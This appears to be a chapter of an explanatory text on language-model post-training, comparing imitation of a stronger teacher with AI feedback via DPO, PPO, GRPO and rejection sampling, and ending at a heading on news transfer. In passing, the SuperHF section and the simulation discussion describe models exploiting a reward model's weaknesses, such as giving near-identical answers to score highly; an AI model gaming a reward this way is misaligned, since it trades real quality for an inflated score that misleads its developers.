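Meta could not easily have hired much better writers for its demonstrations. When AI models do the annotators' work, developers can get better demonstrations just by sending the same prompts to a stronger model. Sharma and colleagues did this in 2024, when they asked whether a strong model is more useful as a teacher, which writes the demonstrations, or as a critic, which judges the answers of the model in training (the student).

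Many developers had already replaced human annotators with models by then. Lambert explains in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods* that at first only people could provide good answers and reliable feedback, and that model-written data worked in this kind of training only once GPT-4-class models existed. Such data also made experiments faster and cheap enough for groups that could not afford annotators.

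### A weak teacher and a strong critic

A common open-source recipe in 2023 began with SFT on public datasets such as ShareGPT, Alpaca and UltraChat, which contained many answers by GPT-3.5. Developers then trained the model on judgments by GPT-4, which was more capable than GPT-3.5. This second step often brought clear gains. Interconnects' *RLHF progress* reports that the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 gained 5 points on a chatbot benchmark in its first pass through the comparisons and another 4 in its second.

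These gains are open to the same objection as the 2020 result. GPT-3.5 supplied the demonstrations, as the Reddit users had, and GPT-4 supplied the judgments, as the trained labellers had. The feedback step changed the training method but also gave the student its first access to GPT-4, so a fair test needs a student that imitates GPT-4 directly.

### Four ways to use the same prompts

Sharma and colleagues used the same set of about 46,000 single-turn ShareGPT prompts in every arm of their experiment. The dataset included GPT-3.5's answers, and the researchers collected new answers to the same prompts from GPT-4 and the first version of Claude. GPT-4 and Claude also provided the feedback. The models being trained were pretrained Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek models.

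The supervised students imitated a teacher's answers to all of the prompts. The feedback students imitated answers to 10% of them, about 4,600, and then learned from a critic's judgments on the other 90%. The researchers included the supervised stage because earlier projects had found that preference training works poorly without one. They could keep it short because, in a test on Llama 7B, using all of the demonstrations was barely better than using a tenth.

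With GPT-4 as the critic, this gives a complete two-by-two design:

| Demonstrations | Judgments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | Over 10 points above the baseline for most students |
| GPT-4, all prompts | None | As good as GPT-3.5 demonstrations with GPT-4 judgments, or better, for every student |
| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | Little or no better than GPT-4 demonstrations alone |

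The results are win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions that did not overlap with the training prompts. An evaluator model compared each of the student's answers with one from an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. The evaluator was always the same model as the critic and was prompted for a verdict in the same way. Feedback training therefore pushed students towards the preferences of the model that evaluated them, and Sharma and colleagues expected this to give those students an advantage.

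### Direct preference optimisation

The feedback students learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO) rather than PPO. DPO uses pairs of answers that a judge has already compared. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring the change in each probability against the supervised model. DPO has the same objective as RLHF but needs no separate reward model and no new answers from the student during training.

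It works because of the exact solution to the RLHF objective, in which training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Solving that equation for the score gives

$$r(x, y) = C(x) + \beta \big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $C(x)$ is the same for every answer to prompt $x$. Only differences between scores matter in the Bradley-Terry model, so $C(x)$ cancels, and the reward model's loss becomes a loss for the student itself:

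$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

At the start of training, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Sharma and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. If the preferred answer becomes 55 times as probable and the rejected one 55 times less probable, the logarithms are about 4 and −4, the difference in scores is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, and the loss falls to 0.51.

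### What GPT-4's answers did for the students

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, feedback from either critic could raise the win rate by more than 10 points, though Llama 7B improved much less with GPT-4's feedback. But the students did at least as well when Sharma and colleagues trained them on the critic's answers instead of GPT-3.5's and used no feedback. The gains alone therefore don't show that feedback is a powerful addition to SFT.

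The clearest figures are for Mistral 7B. Starting from a model supervised on GPT-3.5's demonstrations, DPO on GPT-4's judgments added 14.4 points to the win rate, bringing it to about 71%. SFT on GPT-4's answers added roughly 20 points. A comparison limited to GPT-3.5's demonstrations would have included only the gain from DPO and missed the larger gain from SFT on better demonstrations.

Combining a stronger teacher with AI feedback added almost nothing over imitating the stronger teacher alone. A student that imitated GPT-4 on a tenth of the prompts and then learned from GPT-4's judgments was at best slightly better than one that imitated GPT-4 on all of them. With Claude as both teacher and critic, Llama 7B did worse with feedback than with imitation alone. This is a strong negative interaction, because the same kind of feedback improved most students of the weaker teacher by over 10 points.

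The standard error of a win rate on 805 instructions is about 1.7 points, so two students that appear to match could differ by a few points in either direction. That difference is small compared with the original gains. The researchers also tried three learning rates for SFT but used only one setting for DPO, which may have lowered the win rates of the students trained with feedback.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the gains from AI feedback came "virtually entirely" from using a weaker model as teacher than as critic. Their experiments directly support only half of this, because they showed that strengthening the teacher removed most of the benefit of feedback but never tested a weaker critic. If the gap in ability between teacher and critic is what matters, GPT-3.5's judgments should do little to improve models trained on GPT-3.5's demonstrations.

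Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, weakened the critic, though in a different setting. They kept the pairs of answers fixed and changed only the labeller. Students trained on labels from a 125-million-parameter model did about as well as those trained on human labels, and in some cases better than those trained on GPT-4's labels. Labels from models with 1.3 and 8 billion parameters gave similar results. When the smallest model disagreed with the human labeller, its choice was the better answer nearly half the time.

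A critic can therefore be useful without being a capable writer, so the quality of the demonstrations is a better explanation than the critic's strength. Feedback helps when the student model still has room to improve after learning from the demonstrations, and GPT-3.5's answers left a lot of room. But Tao and Li had trained their small labeller on human comparisons, whereas they gave GPT-4 only written instructions. Their 125-million-parameter model was weak in general but trained for this task, so its success does not show how a weak critic would do without that training.

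### Exchanging the comparisons of Llama and Mistral

Llama 7B's gain may have been small because its answers were too poor for it to learn much from comparisons between them, or because the model itself was unable to benefit from preference training. To test these explanations separately, Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B on comparisons of Mistral 7B's answers, and Mistral 7B on comparisons of Llama 7B's.

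| Student | Comparisons of Llama 7B's answers | Comparisons of Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The choice of pretrained model mattered far more than whose answers the critic had judged. Changing the model moved the win rate by 23.5 points whichever comparisons it learned from, while changing the comparisons moved it by 2.6 points, about one standard error of the difference. Sharma and colleagues suggest that what a model can learn from preferences depends on the representations it acquired in pretraining.

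The two sets of comparisons may have been more alike than their labels suggest. According to the project's code instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the code by default pairs each of the student's answers with GPT-3.5's answer to the same prompt. If the exchange followed that default, half of the text was the same in both sets. The experiment would then show that Llama gained little even from comparisons that included better answers than its own, but not that the source of the answers never matters.

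### A simulated choice among 100 answers

Sharma and colleagues built a simulation to explain how imitation could beat feedback from an accurate judge. It consists of 100 possible answers ranked by their true reward, with no prompts or text. A strong teacher mostly gives answers near the 80th percentile, and a weak student near the 40th.

The supervised student is trained on 500,000 of the teacher's answers and learns to give each answer as often as the teacher did. It also ends up near the 80th percentile, with the same spread of better and worse answers as the teacher.

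For the feedback student, the researchers drew 500,000 pairs of answers from the weak student and used the true reward to label the preferred answer in each pair. They fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to these labels, then calculated the exact result of training against it, with $\beta$ at 0.1, by multiplying the student's starting probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. The feedback student improved, but its average reward stayed well below that of the student that imitated the teacher.

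Invented numbers show why. Suppose the weak student's answers follow a bell curve centred on the 40th percentile with a standard deviation of 8, and that the reward rises by 0.02 with each percentile. Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential moves its centre and leaves its width unchanged:

$$\text{new centre} = 40 + 8^2 \times \frac{0.02}{0.1} \approx 53$$

The 80th percentile is five standard deviations above the student's starting point. The 500,000 pairs contain a million answers, and we would expect fewer than one of them to be that good. The judge never has the chance to prefer such an answer, so nothing in the data teaches the student to give one. The teacher's demonstrations contain hundreds of thousands of answers near that level.

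A weaker penalty would move the student further. In the invented example, lowering $\beta$ to 0.032 would bring the centre to 80 if the reward model scored the answers there correctly. But the reward model would have to extrapolate those scores from comparisons of much worse answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says more generally that training hard on a preference objective can expose gaps in the feedback data. Sharma and colleagues likewise expect a student with a low $\beta$ to exploit the reward model's errors.

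The ranking reverses if the student is good enough to sometimes surpass the teacher. A student centred on the 70th percentile with the same spread would give an answer at or above the 80th about one time in ten. Feedback with $\beta$ at 0.1 would then move its centre to about 83, past the teacher. Feedback can also do better than imitation by making the student more consistent, since imitation copies the teacher's occasional bad answers. How much this helps depends on the measure, because one terrible answer can pull down an average reward but counts as only one loss in a win rate.

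The simulation fits the usual pipeline well. When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, the comparisons contained few answers as good as GPT-4's, so the student could not learn what such answers look like, even from GPT-4's judgments. The simulation fits less well when GPT-4 was the teacher. One answer in each pair then came from GPT-4, so a lack of good answers cannot explain why feedback added so little. A likelier explanation is that GPT-4 mostly favoured its own answers, which the supervised student had already learned to imitate.

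Sharma and colleagues' finding that imitation succeeds applies to distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one that someone else has already trained. A laboratory training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to imitate, so feedback on its model's own best answers may be the only way to improve it.

### Comparisons that contain demonstrations

Sharma and colleagues paired the student's answer with the teacher's, whereas in ordinary RLHF both answers come from the model in training. They also tried the ordinary pairing, but chose the mixed pairs because they produced better students. This tested feedback in its stronger form, but it also blurred the distinction between feedback and demonstrations. When the critic prefers the teacher's answer, DPO raises the probability of that answer, so the comparison is partly a demonstration.

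Other projects also blur the distinction between demonstrations and judgments. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), which reports experiments run in 2024, GPT-4o wrote model answers and also rated every candidate. GPT-4o's own answer was the preferred one in 23% to 67% of the selected pairs, depending on the training round. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) pairs a reference text with the model's own continuation for its text-generation task. When the reference always counts as the winner, the only judgment in the "preference" is the decision to trust the reference.

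*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) notes that DPO's effectiveness depends heavily on how researchers construct the preference pairs. A finding that "feedback" did or did not beat imitation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who wrote the answers.

### DPO and online reinforcement learning

PPO can reinforce improvements that appear in the student's new answers, whereas DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. *Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as an advantage of DPO because it saves work, and notes that DPO also outperformed PPO when DPO's developers tested it on Reddit summaries. But *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) says that training on fixed comparisons mostly shifts probability among behaviors the model already has, and may not correct errors that appear only when the model continues its own text.

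Sharma and colleagues later added a test of PPO on Mistral 7B. The best of five settings raised the win rate by 3.4 points over the supervised model, and the worst lowered it by 0.9. Both results are far below the gains of 14.4 points from DPO and roughly 20 from imitating GPT-4. The researchers suspect PPO did badly because they had little computation available for it, and they updated only a small set of added parameters.

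The reward model may also have contributed. It predicted GPT-4's choice in 84% of unseen pairs, but each pair contained one answer by GPT-3.5 and one by the student, so some of that accuracy could have come from recognising which model wrote each answer. Recognising the writer would not help the reward model rank several answers by the same student, as PPO requires.

This test is too weak to show that online training cannot compete with a better teacher. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports better results for PPO, which outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. Better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. If differences of that size carried over to AlpacaEval, a student trained well with PPO would have come somewhat closer to GPT-4's student without matching it.

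### A judge that may recognise its own pupils

Sharma and colleagues point out that using the critic as the evaluator favours feedback. This choice may also favour imitation, because GPT-4 judged the student that had imitated it, and *Preference Leakage* found that AI judges are biased towards students trained on their own output. Imitation's win is a conservative result only if this bias is smaller than the advantage feedback gets from training on the judge's verdicts, and nobody has measured the two together.

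*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* suggests that the choice of judge could matter a great deal. A student model gained 13.6 points against GPT-4o when GPT-4o rated the training answers, and 8.4 points when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated them. GPT-4o judged the final contest in both cases. The 5.2-point difference could mean that GPT-4o gave better ratings or that, as the final judge, it favored a student trained on its ratings, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

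Repeating the experiment with Claude leaves the same problem, because Claude filled all three roles. The simplest check would be to have Claude judge GPT-4's students and GPT-4 judge Claude's, with people judging a sample of both. Sharma and colleagues also used the original version of AlpacaEval, which does not adjust for length, so longer answers could account for some of the success of GPT-4's students.

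### Preference training on the same good answers

Some later experiments test the claim that preferences become redundant once the demonstrations are good enough. They keep the good answers fixed and measure whether also showing the model worse ones helps.

*Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) found a large benefit. The project trained a model to reconstruct a teacher's reasoning, and then used the reconstructions to train students. One version of the reconstructing model learned by SFT from genuine reasoning by several teachers. Another learned by DPO, with the same genuine texts as the preferred examples and synthetic ones as the rejected examples. Students of the DPO version scored higher on all five benchmarks:

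| Benchmark | Students of the SFT version | Students of the DPO version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.7% | 57.9% |
| 2 | 19.6% | 33.2% |
| 3 | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| 4 | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 29.8% | 32.2% |

Preferences still helped here even though the demonstrations were good, probably because the synthetic texts showed the model which mistakes to avoid, which it could not learn by imitating the genuine texts alone. Sharma and colleagues' student models also received this kind of information, but it helped them little when GPT-4 was the teacher. The tasks differ too much to say why. Reconstructing somebody's reasoning may depend on small differences that SFT treats like any other choice of words, whereas a general chatbot can achieve most of its win rate by resembling GPT-4 overall.

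*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap in the same direction. A model fine-tuned on 951 good answers scored 7.29 out of 10 on a chatbot benchmark. A model trained with a preference method on 1,871 answers, made up of the same good ones and a set of poor ones, scored 7.50. Training the second model also updated fewer parameters, so according to the paper, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the method or of the way the model was updated. At most, it shows that imitating the good answers did not fully reproduce the second model's score.

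These experiments weaken the case for a general rule that feedback is pointless when the teacher is strong. They don't contradict the narrower finding about the 2023 recipe, that a model trained on GPT-3.5's demonstrations improved no more from GPT-4's feedback than it would have from imitating GPT-4.

### Why the result may not carry over to people

Sharma and colleagues decline to extend their conclusion to human feedback. People asked to write thousands of answers may have little reason to make each one good, and may not know enough to answer every question well. Yet they may prefer long, detailed answers when they see them. Human demonstrations would then be worse than the answers human judges reward, and training on feedback could reduce that difference. There is almost no such difference when GPT-4 both writes the demonstrations and judges the answers.

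When a model supplies both demonstrations and comparisons, a comparison can also cost more than a demonstration. A developer who replaces people with models but keeps the procedure used with people may therefore be paying more for the less useful kind of data.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models trained on AI judgments gave results comparable to those trained on human judgments, in summarisation and in helpful and harmless dialogue. This is some independent evidence that a difference in how much feedback helps comes from the demonstrations, because if human and AI judgments are roughly interchangeable, the choice of judge is less likely to explain it.

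This explanation of RLHF's success is close to the confound itself. It implies that feedback would add less if people wrote as well as they judge, as it did when GPT-4 supplied the demonstrations. Wu and colleagues' experiment on book passages is a reason not to take this too far, because careful writers supplied its demonstrations and comparisons still improved the models with less labour than writing more demonstrations would have taken. Carelessness cannot explain that gain, although even careful writers may produce summaries that they would rank below a model's best.

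## Using feedback without reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues' feedback models had both the labellers' judgments and reinforcement learning, so their experiment doesn't show how much of any improvement came from the information in the judgments and how much from the algorithm that used it. The blogger nostalgebraist had raised this question in 2020. To separate the two effects, researchers give the same judgments to methods without reinforcement learning.

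### Simpler ways to use a judgment

If a labeller prefers summary B of the beach post to summary A, the simplest way to use her choice is to add B to the demonstrations and discard A. This method, SFT on preferred outputs, needs no reward model, but it can use only summaries that somebody has judged. Best-of-N uses a reward model to rank new summaries and leaves the summariser unchanged. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning then trains the summariser on the selected summaries, so that it writes similar ones at the first attempt. Researchers can do this once or repeat it with new summaries from the improved model.

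| Method | What it adds to the method in the row above |
|---|---|
| SFT on preferred outputs | (Compared with ordinary SFT) the labellers' choices |
| Best-of-N | A reward model that can rank summaries nobody has judged |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, once | Training on the selected summaries |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, repeated | New summaries from the improved model |
| Reinforcement learning | Learning from poor summaries as well as good ones, usually with more frequent sampling |

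The counting argument behind best-of-N also shows what the other methods could achieve under ideal conditions. Suppose labellers always pick the better of two summaries by the same model. A model that imitated the preferred summaries perfectly would then beat the original two thirds of the time. If a reward model picked the best of four, the figure would be 80%. In a second round, each of the four new summaries would already be as good as the best of four old ones, so the winner would be as good as the best of 16. After $k$ rounds,

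$$\text{win rate against the original model} = \frac{N^k}{N^k + 1}$$

Three rounds with N = 4 would reach 98%, the same as best-of-64, using 12 summaries per post instead of 64. Real models fall short because they imitate imperfectly. Each round also selects for summaries that the reward model scores too highly, so the score rises faster than the quality.

### Best-of-N in the 2020 experiment

Stiennon and colleagues tried best-of-N on the Reddit posts with their 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and N as high as 2,048. In one version they kept the summary with the highest ROUGE score, which measures resemblance to the Reddit reference. In others they kept the summary scored highest by a reward model trained on the labellers' judgments. With ROUGE, people's preference for the selected summaries peaked at a smaller N and at a much lower level. The selection procedure was the same, so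 the difference came from the information in the scores.

The same appendix compares best-of-N with PPO. Average reward rises with a larger N under best-of-N and with a weaker KL penalty under PPO. At a given average reward, labellers judged the two methods' summaries similar in quality, although PPO had moved farther from the supervised model. The final 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model ended 18 nats from its starting point, whereas even best-of-512 moves at most 5.2 nats.

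This suggests that the 2020 gain came mainly from the labellers' judgments, as captured by the reward model, rather than from reinforcement learning itself. PPO reduced the compute needed to produce each summary, because the trained model writes only one, while best-of-512 writes 512 and keeps the best. But training the larger feedback model took about 320 GPU-days.

The evidence is limited, however, because Stiennon and colleagues report the result in one sentence and publish no data for it. They also compare the methods at equal reward, so their result doesn't show how large N would have to be to match the final feedback models. If no practical N is large enough, PPO did improve quality beyond what best-of-N could achieve.

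If the result holds, the supervised baseline in 2020 was held back mainly by having no access to the labellers' standard, not by lacking PPO. This makes the confound more important. But best-of-N also learned the standard from comparisons, so its success doesn't show that summaries written by the labellers would have conveyed that standard equally well.

### SuperHF and its supervised baselines

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, compared several of these methods on questions to a chatbot. SuperHF itself is repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a penalty for drifting. The model writes several answers to a prompt, for example 16, and a reward model picks the best. The model then takes one training step on the selected answers before writing new ones. If $q$ is the distribution of the selected answers and $\pi_0$ is the original model, the loss is

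$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

Minimising the first term is ordinary SFT on the selected answers. The second term keeps the model close to its starting point. Without it, the model received the highest rewards but gave very similar answers to different prompts, so a model can exploit a reward model's weaknesses even without reinforcement learning.

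Every model in the study started from LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained one supervised baseline, Instruct, on 12,379 demonstrations and another, FeedME, on the preferred answers in 49,516 comparisons. They applied PPO and SuperHF to the untuned model and to both baselines. They then scored answers to about 1,000 new prompts with a second reward model, which had been trained on different prompts from the reward model used for PPO and SuperHF.

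| Starting model | Change in reward with PPO | Change in reward with SuperHF |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned LLaMA-7B | No significant gain | Gain |
| FeedME | Marginal gain | Marginal gain |
| Instruct | Large gain | Larger gain |

Best-of-16 scored higher than some of the trained models, but PPO and SuperHF both beat Best-of-16 when they started from Instruct. GPT-4 then judged 640 pairs of answers from eight models. SuperHF starting from Instruct came first overall, the two PPO models did less well than before, and the supervised baselines remained competitive. But in direct contests, FeedME beat SuperHF, SuperHF beat the Alpaca model, and Alpaca beat FeedME. This cycle can't be explained by a single scale of quality, so the overall ranking is less informative than it looks.

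These results fit the 2020 appendix, because a supervised method used the reward model at least as well as PPO did, although no people judged the answers. But the PPO baseline was weak. In tuning, 37% of the PPO runs diverged and only 15.0% increased the reward, while 85.4% of the SuperHF runs increased it. Mukobi and colleagues spent months getting PPO to an acceptable level. With the best settings, the two methods varied about equally between random seeds, and SuperHF took about six times as long to train. The study is good evidence that SuperHF is easier to get working, but weaker evidence that it equals PPO at its best.

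### A controlled test on counting puzzles

Chaudhry's 2026 experiment tests the algorithm more directly, because both methods learn from the same program, which checks the answers. The experiment included the easy and mixed puzzles and a third set that Chaudhry chose to suit reinforcement learning.

In one of the easier puzzles, the model starts with the whole numbers from 7 to 32, keeps the multiples of 7, and triples them. It then divides each result by 7, subtracts 9 from the remainder, and reports the most frequent value, which is −9. Each puzzle has only one correct answer, a whole number, so the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for any other.

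The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, samples eight answers to a puzzle and calculates an advantage for each:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that puzzle.

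GRPO therefore learns mainly from puzzles that the model solves only some of the time. This automatic selection might explain reinforcement learning's advantage. If so, a supervised method should do as well when trained on the same puzzles. To test this, Chaudhry took the 100 mixed puzzles and kept the 73 that the untrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts.

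Before any training, Chaudhry registered three hypotheses and the results that would refute them. A difference counted only if it was more than twice the standard deviation between seeds and was in the same direction on a separate set of harder puzzles.

| Registered hypothesis | Result on the main test |
|---|---|
| Mixed puzzles help both methods more than easy ones | Rejection sampling gained 3.7 points; GRPO's 4.4-point gain did not meet the criterion |
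| Selecting puzzles recovers much of GRPO's lead for rejection sampling | Rejection sampling did 2.7 points worse than on all the mixed puzzles |
| GRPO still leads on the selected puzzles | GRPO led by 10.9 points |

On the selected puzzles, GRPO answered 77.8% of the test correctly. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning answered 66.9% correctly, slightly below the untrained model's 67.3%. GRPO led rejection sampling by at least 10.3 points with each of the three seeds. The registered plan was to sample equally, but GRPO used 19,200 sampled answers here and rejection sampling only 14,016. This difference probably matters little, because GRPO also led by 8.4 points on the easy puzzles and 9.2 points on the mixed puzzles, where sampling was equal.

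The training data for rejection sampling had come only from the untrained model's answers. Chaudhry then ran three rounds on the selected puzzles, taking new answers from the latest model each time and keeping the total number of answers about the same. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points to 70.1%. That is about 30% of GRPO's 10.9-point lead, but the share is uncertain because the improvement is not much larger than the changes from re-evaluating a model on another machine. In an exploratory test that allowed answers twice as long, GRPO led single-round rejection sampling by 15.0 points and the three-round version by 11.9, so repetition recovered only about a fifth of the gap.

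The remaining 70% isn't due only to the algorithm either. GRPO sampled new answers 300 times instead of three, learned from wrong answers as well as right ones, and used a higher learning rate. Chaudhry cites two 2025 studies, by Xiong and colleagues and by Samineni and colleagues, in which supervised methods performed nearly as well as GRPO when they sampled from the current model at every iteration. Frequent sampling may therefore explain much of the difference. SuperHF also sampled at every step, which could be one reason it performed about as well as PPO.

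Two control runs kept GRPO and changed only the reward. Accuracy fell to 47.7% with a random reward and to 63.7% with a reward for stating an answer in the right format, whether or not it was correct. Each control had only one seed, but both did worse than the untrained model, so GRPO was of little use without information about which answers were right.

GRPO's gain came largely from the hard puzzles. After GRPO training on the selected set, the model solved 52.7% of them, while the untrained model solved 29.0% and the rejection-sampling models no more than 29.7%. But when Chaudhry gave the untrained model 64 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, it solved 98% of them at least once, slightly more than the GRPO models did. Training made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve occasionally, without noticeably widening the range it could solve.

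Chaudhry's result does not contradict the 2020 appendix, because the two comparisons measure different things. Stiennon and colleagues asked whether two methods with the same reward produce equally good summaries. On Chaudhry's puzzles, the reward is accuracy, so two methods with the same reward are equally accurate by definition. Chaudhry instead measured how much reward each method could reach, and GRPO reached more. That result covers only one version of rejection sampling, one synthetic task and one small model, with a small set of added parameters trained and three seeds per arm.

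### Does supervised training only memorise?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made a broader argument for reinforcement learning in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They argued that supervised models memorise their training data, while reinforcement learning teaches rules that carry over to new versions of a task. They tested both methods on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task with images of real streets. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the model was an 11-billion-parameter Llama that accepts text and images. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did well on the versions used in training but poorly on the new ones, and reinforcement learning improved performance on both. SFT was still useful as a first stage because it stabilised the format of the answers.

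*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* reproduced the supervised failure and then looked for its cause. One task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on correct moves without any reasoning, solved 98% of puzzles with the usual commands (up, down, left, right). When the instructions renamed the commands, it solved none.

The researchers then built a fake version of the game in which the instructions asked for numbers but the scorer accepted only the original words. The model solved 93% of these puzzles. It could still plan the moves, but it ignored the instructions, which had never varied in its training data. The researchers therefore varied the command names in the demonstrations and tried demonstrations with step-by-step reasoning.

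| Training | Usual commands | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on moves, varied commands | 91% | 92% | 89% | 84% | 9% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 73% | 80% | 22% | 28% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 97% | 98% | 100% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 76% | 69% | 55% | 10% |

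Varying the commands in the training data raised the success rate on renamed commands from zero to at least 84%, with the same supervised loss. SFT can therefore generalise to new instructions, and a narrow set of demonstrations can make it look far worse than it is.

The table is less convincing as a comparison of the methods. Reinforcement learning could also benefit from varied commands, so a closer comparison is with SFT on reasoning and fixed commands. That model did better on the larger grid but worse on the mixed symbols. The reasoning demonstrations also came from a model that the researchers had first trained with reinforcement learning on the same task. A Llama model trained with reinforcement learning solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles, so it had barely learned the game. In the card game, the Llama model trained this way still scored 37% on five-card hands, compared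 with 23% for the best supervised version.

Hou and colleagues found that SFT could match reinforcement learning once it had as many sampled solutions. They also compared solutions from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model, with solutions from the 7-billion-parameter model they had already trained with reinforcement learning. Both sets improved performance in mathematics about as much as reinforcement learning did, but the smaller model's solutions carried over better to other subjects. A mixture with 30% from the larger model did better still. The quality of a demonstration can thus depend on which model is trained on it, and a more capable model doesn't always produce more useful demonstrations.

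Some of the failures look like problems with answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the untrained model scored 9.2% and the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. The model trained with SFT on one solution per problem from the larger model scored 1.1%. Guessing would score higher, so this model had probably stopped giving answers in a form the scorer accepted. On a test of action planning, however, the model trained with SFT on the smaller model's solutions scored 58.0%, compared with 50.1% for the one trained with reinforcement learning. The averages used to support the labels "generalises" and "memorises" therefore reflect both reasoning and the ability to follow format instructions.

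To explain why more solutions helped, Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods used in them. It identified 138 methods, many of them rare, and larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. They also proved, for a very simplified model, that reinforcement learning learns every correct method equally well, while SFT carries over only to methods that are common enough in its data. This gives reinforcement learning a real advantage when demonstrations are narrow, but broader demonstrations can remove it.

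Both replies make a good case that narrow or scarce data caused much of the apparent memorising. But their best supervised datasets relied on models trained with reinforcement learning, so the argument for SFT is strongest for a laboratory that already has such a model or can use someone else's.

### From checkable answers to summaries

When a learned reward model supplies the scores, as in every summarisation experiment, one method may win by exploiting the model's errors. On a counting puzzle, a program checks the answers, so a higher score means more correct answers. Chaudhry's results therefore show that reinforcement learning can have an advantage that does not come from better prompts or better feedback. The Sokoban results show that demonstrations with poor coverage can create a large advantage of a different kind.

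Neither result shows how large these effects are for summaries. GRPO's higher reward is useful when the reward is correctness, but too much training against the 2020 reward model made the summaries worse. Some of the extra reward from a stronger algorithm may therefore not benefit readers.

The demonstrations also differ in kind, because a puzzle solution is right or wrong no matter who wrote it. Experiments with a checker therefore cannot reproduce the mismatch between Reddit's writers and OpenAI's judges. Puzzle solutions are also much longer than the Reddit summaries, so errors have more chances to compound.

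The dispute over generalisation matters little for the main 2020 result, because Stiennon and colleagues trained and tested their models on the same kind of Reddit posts. It matters more for their test on news articles, where the supervised models might have suffered because the Reddit summaries were narrow as well as flawed.

A closer test of the algorithm would repeat Chaudhry's experimental arms on the Reddit posts, with the same reward model and number of sampled summaries for each arm, and with new human judges. It would include rejection sampling that draws new summaries as often as PPO does. OpenAI released its 64,832 comparisons, so researchers could train the reward model without collecting more and would need people only to judge the finished summaries.

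## What the confound does to the reported summarisation results

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues claimed that their models trained on human feedback write better summaries than the Reddit references, beat much larger supervised models, and transfer better to news. They also claimed that optimising the reward model beats optimising ROUGE, a measure of shared wording. All four claims hold for the models they tested, but the missing baseline matters for any wider conclusion drawn from them.

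| Claim | What the experiments show | What they cannot show without better written summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the references | Labellers preferred the models' summaries to Reddit users' | The models write better than careful people |
| Beats larger supervised models | Adding comparisons helped more than a tenfold increase in size | Comparisons teach summarising better than demonstrations |
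| Transfers better to news | Feedback improved a Reddit-trained model's news summaries | Models trained on demonstrations transfer poorly |
| Reward model beats ROUGE | The labellers' standard is a better target than resemblance to Reddit users' summaries | It is a better target than resemblance to good summaries |

### The win over the references

The first claim does not depend on a supervised baseline, because labellers compared the models' summaries directly with the references. But a reference can be a poor summary. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* includes a post by a 22-year-old who lives with a girlfriend and has developed feelings for a friend. The reference is a string of fragments that ends "would like it to disappear, though it doesn't". That project's largest reward model scored the reference at −1.7 and a small PPO model's summary at 2.9, which corresponds to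 odds of about 90 to 1 in favour of the PPO summary. This is a single example, and many references are better. Still, a win over texts of this kind does not show how a model would do against someone trying to write a good summary.

The confound affects the second claim most, because people often cite that claim as evidence for reinforcement learning over imitation. Judging it requires an estimate of how well a supervised model would do with better demonstrations.

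### The transfer to news articles

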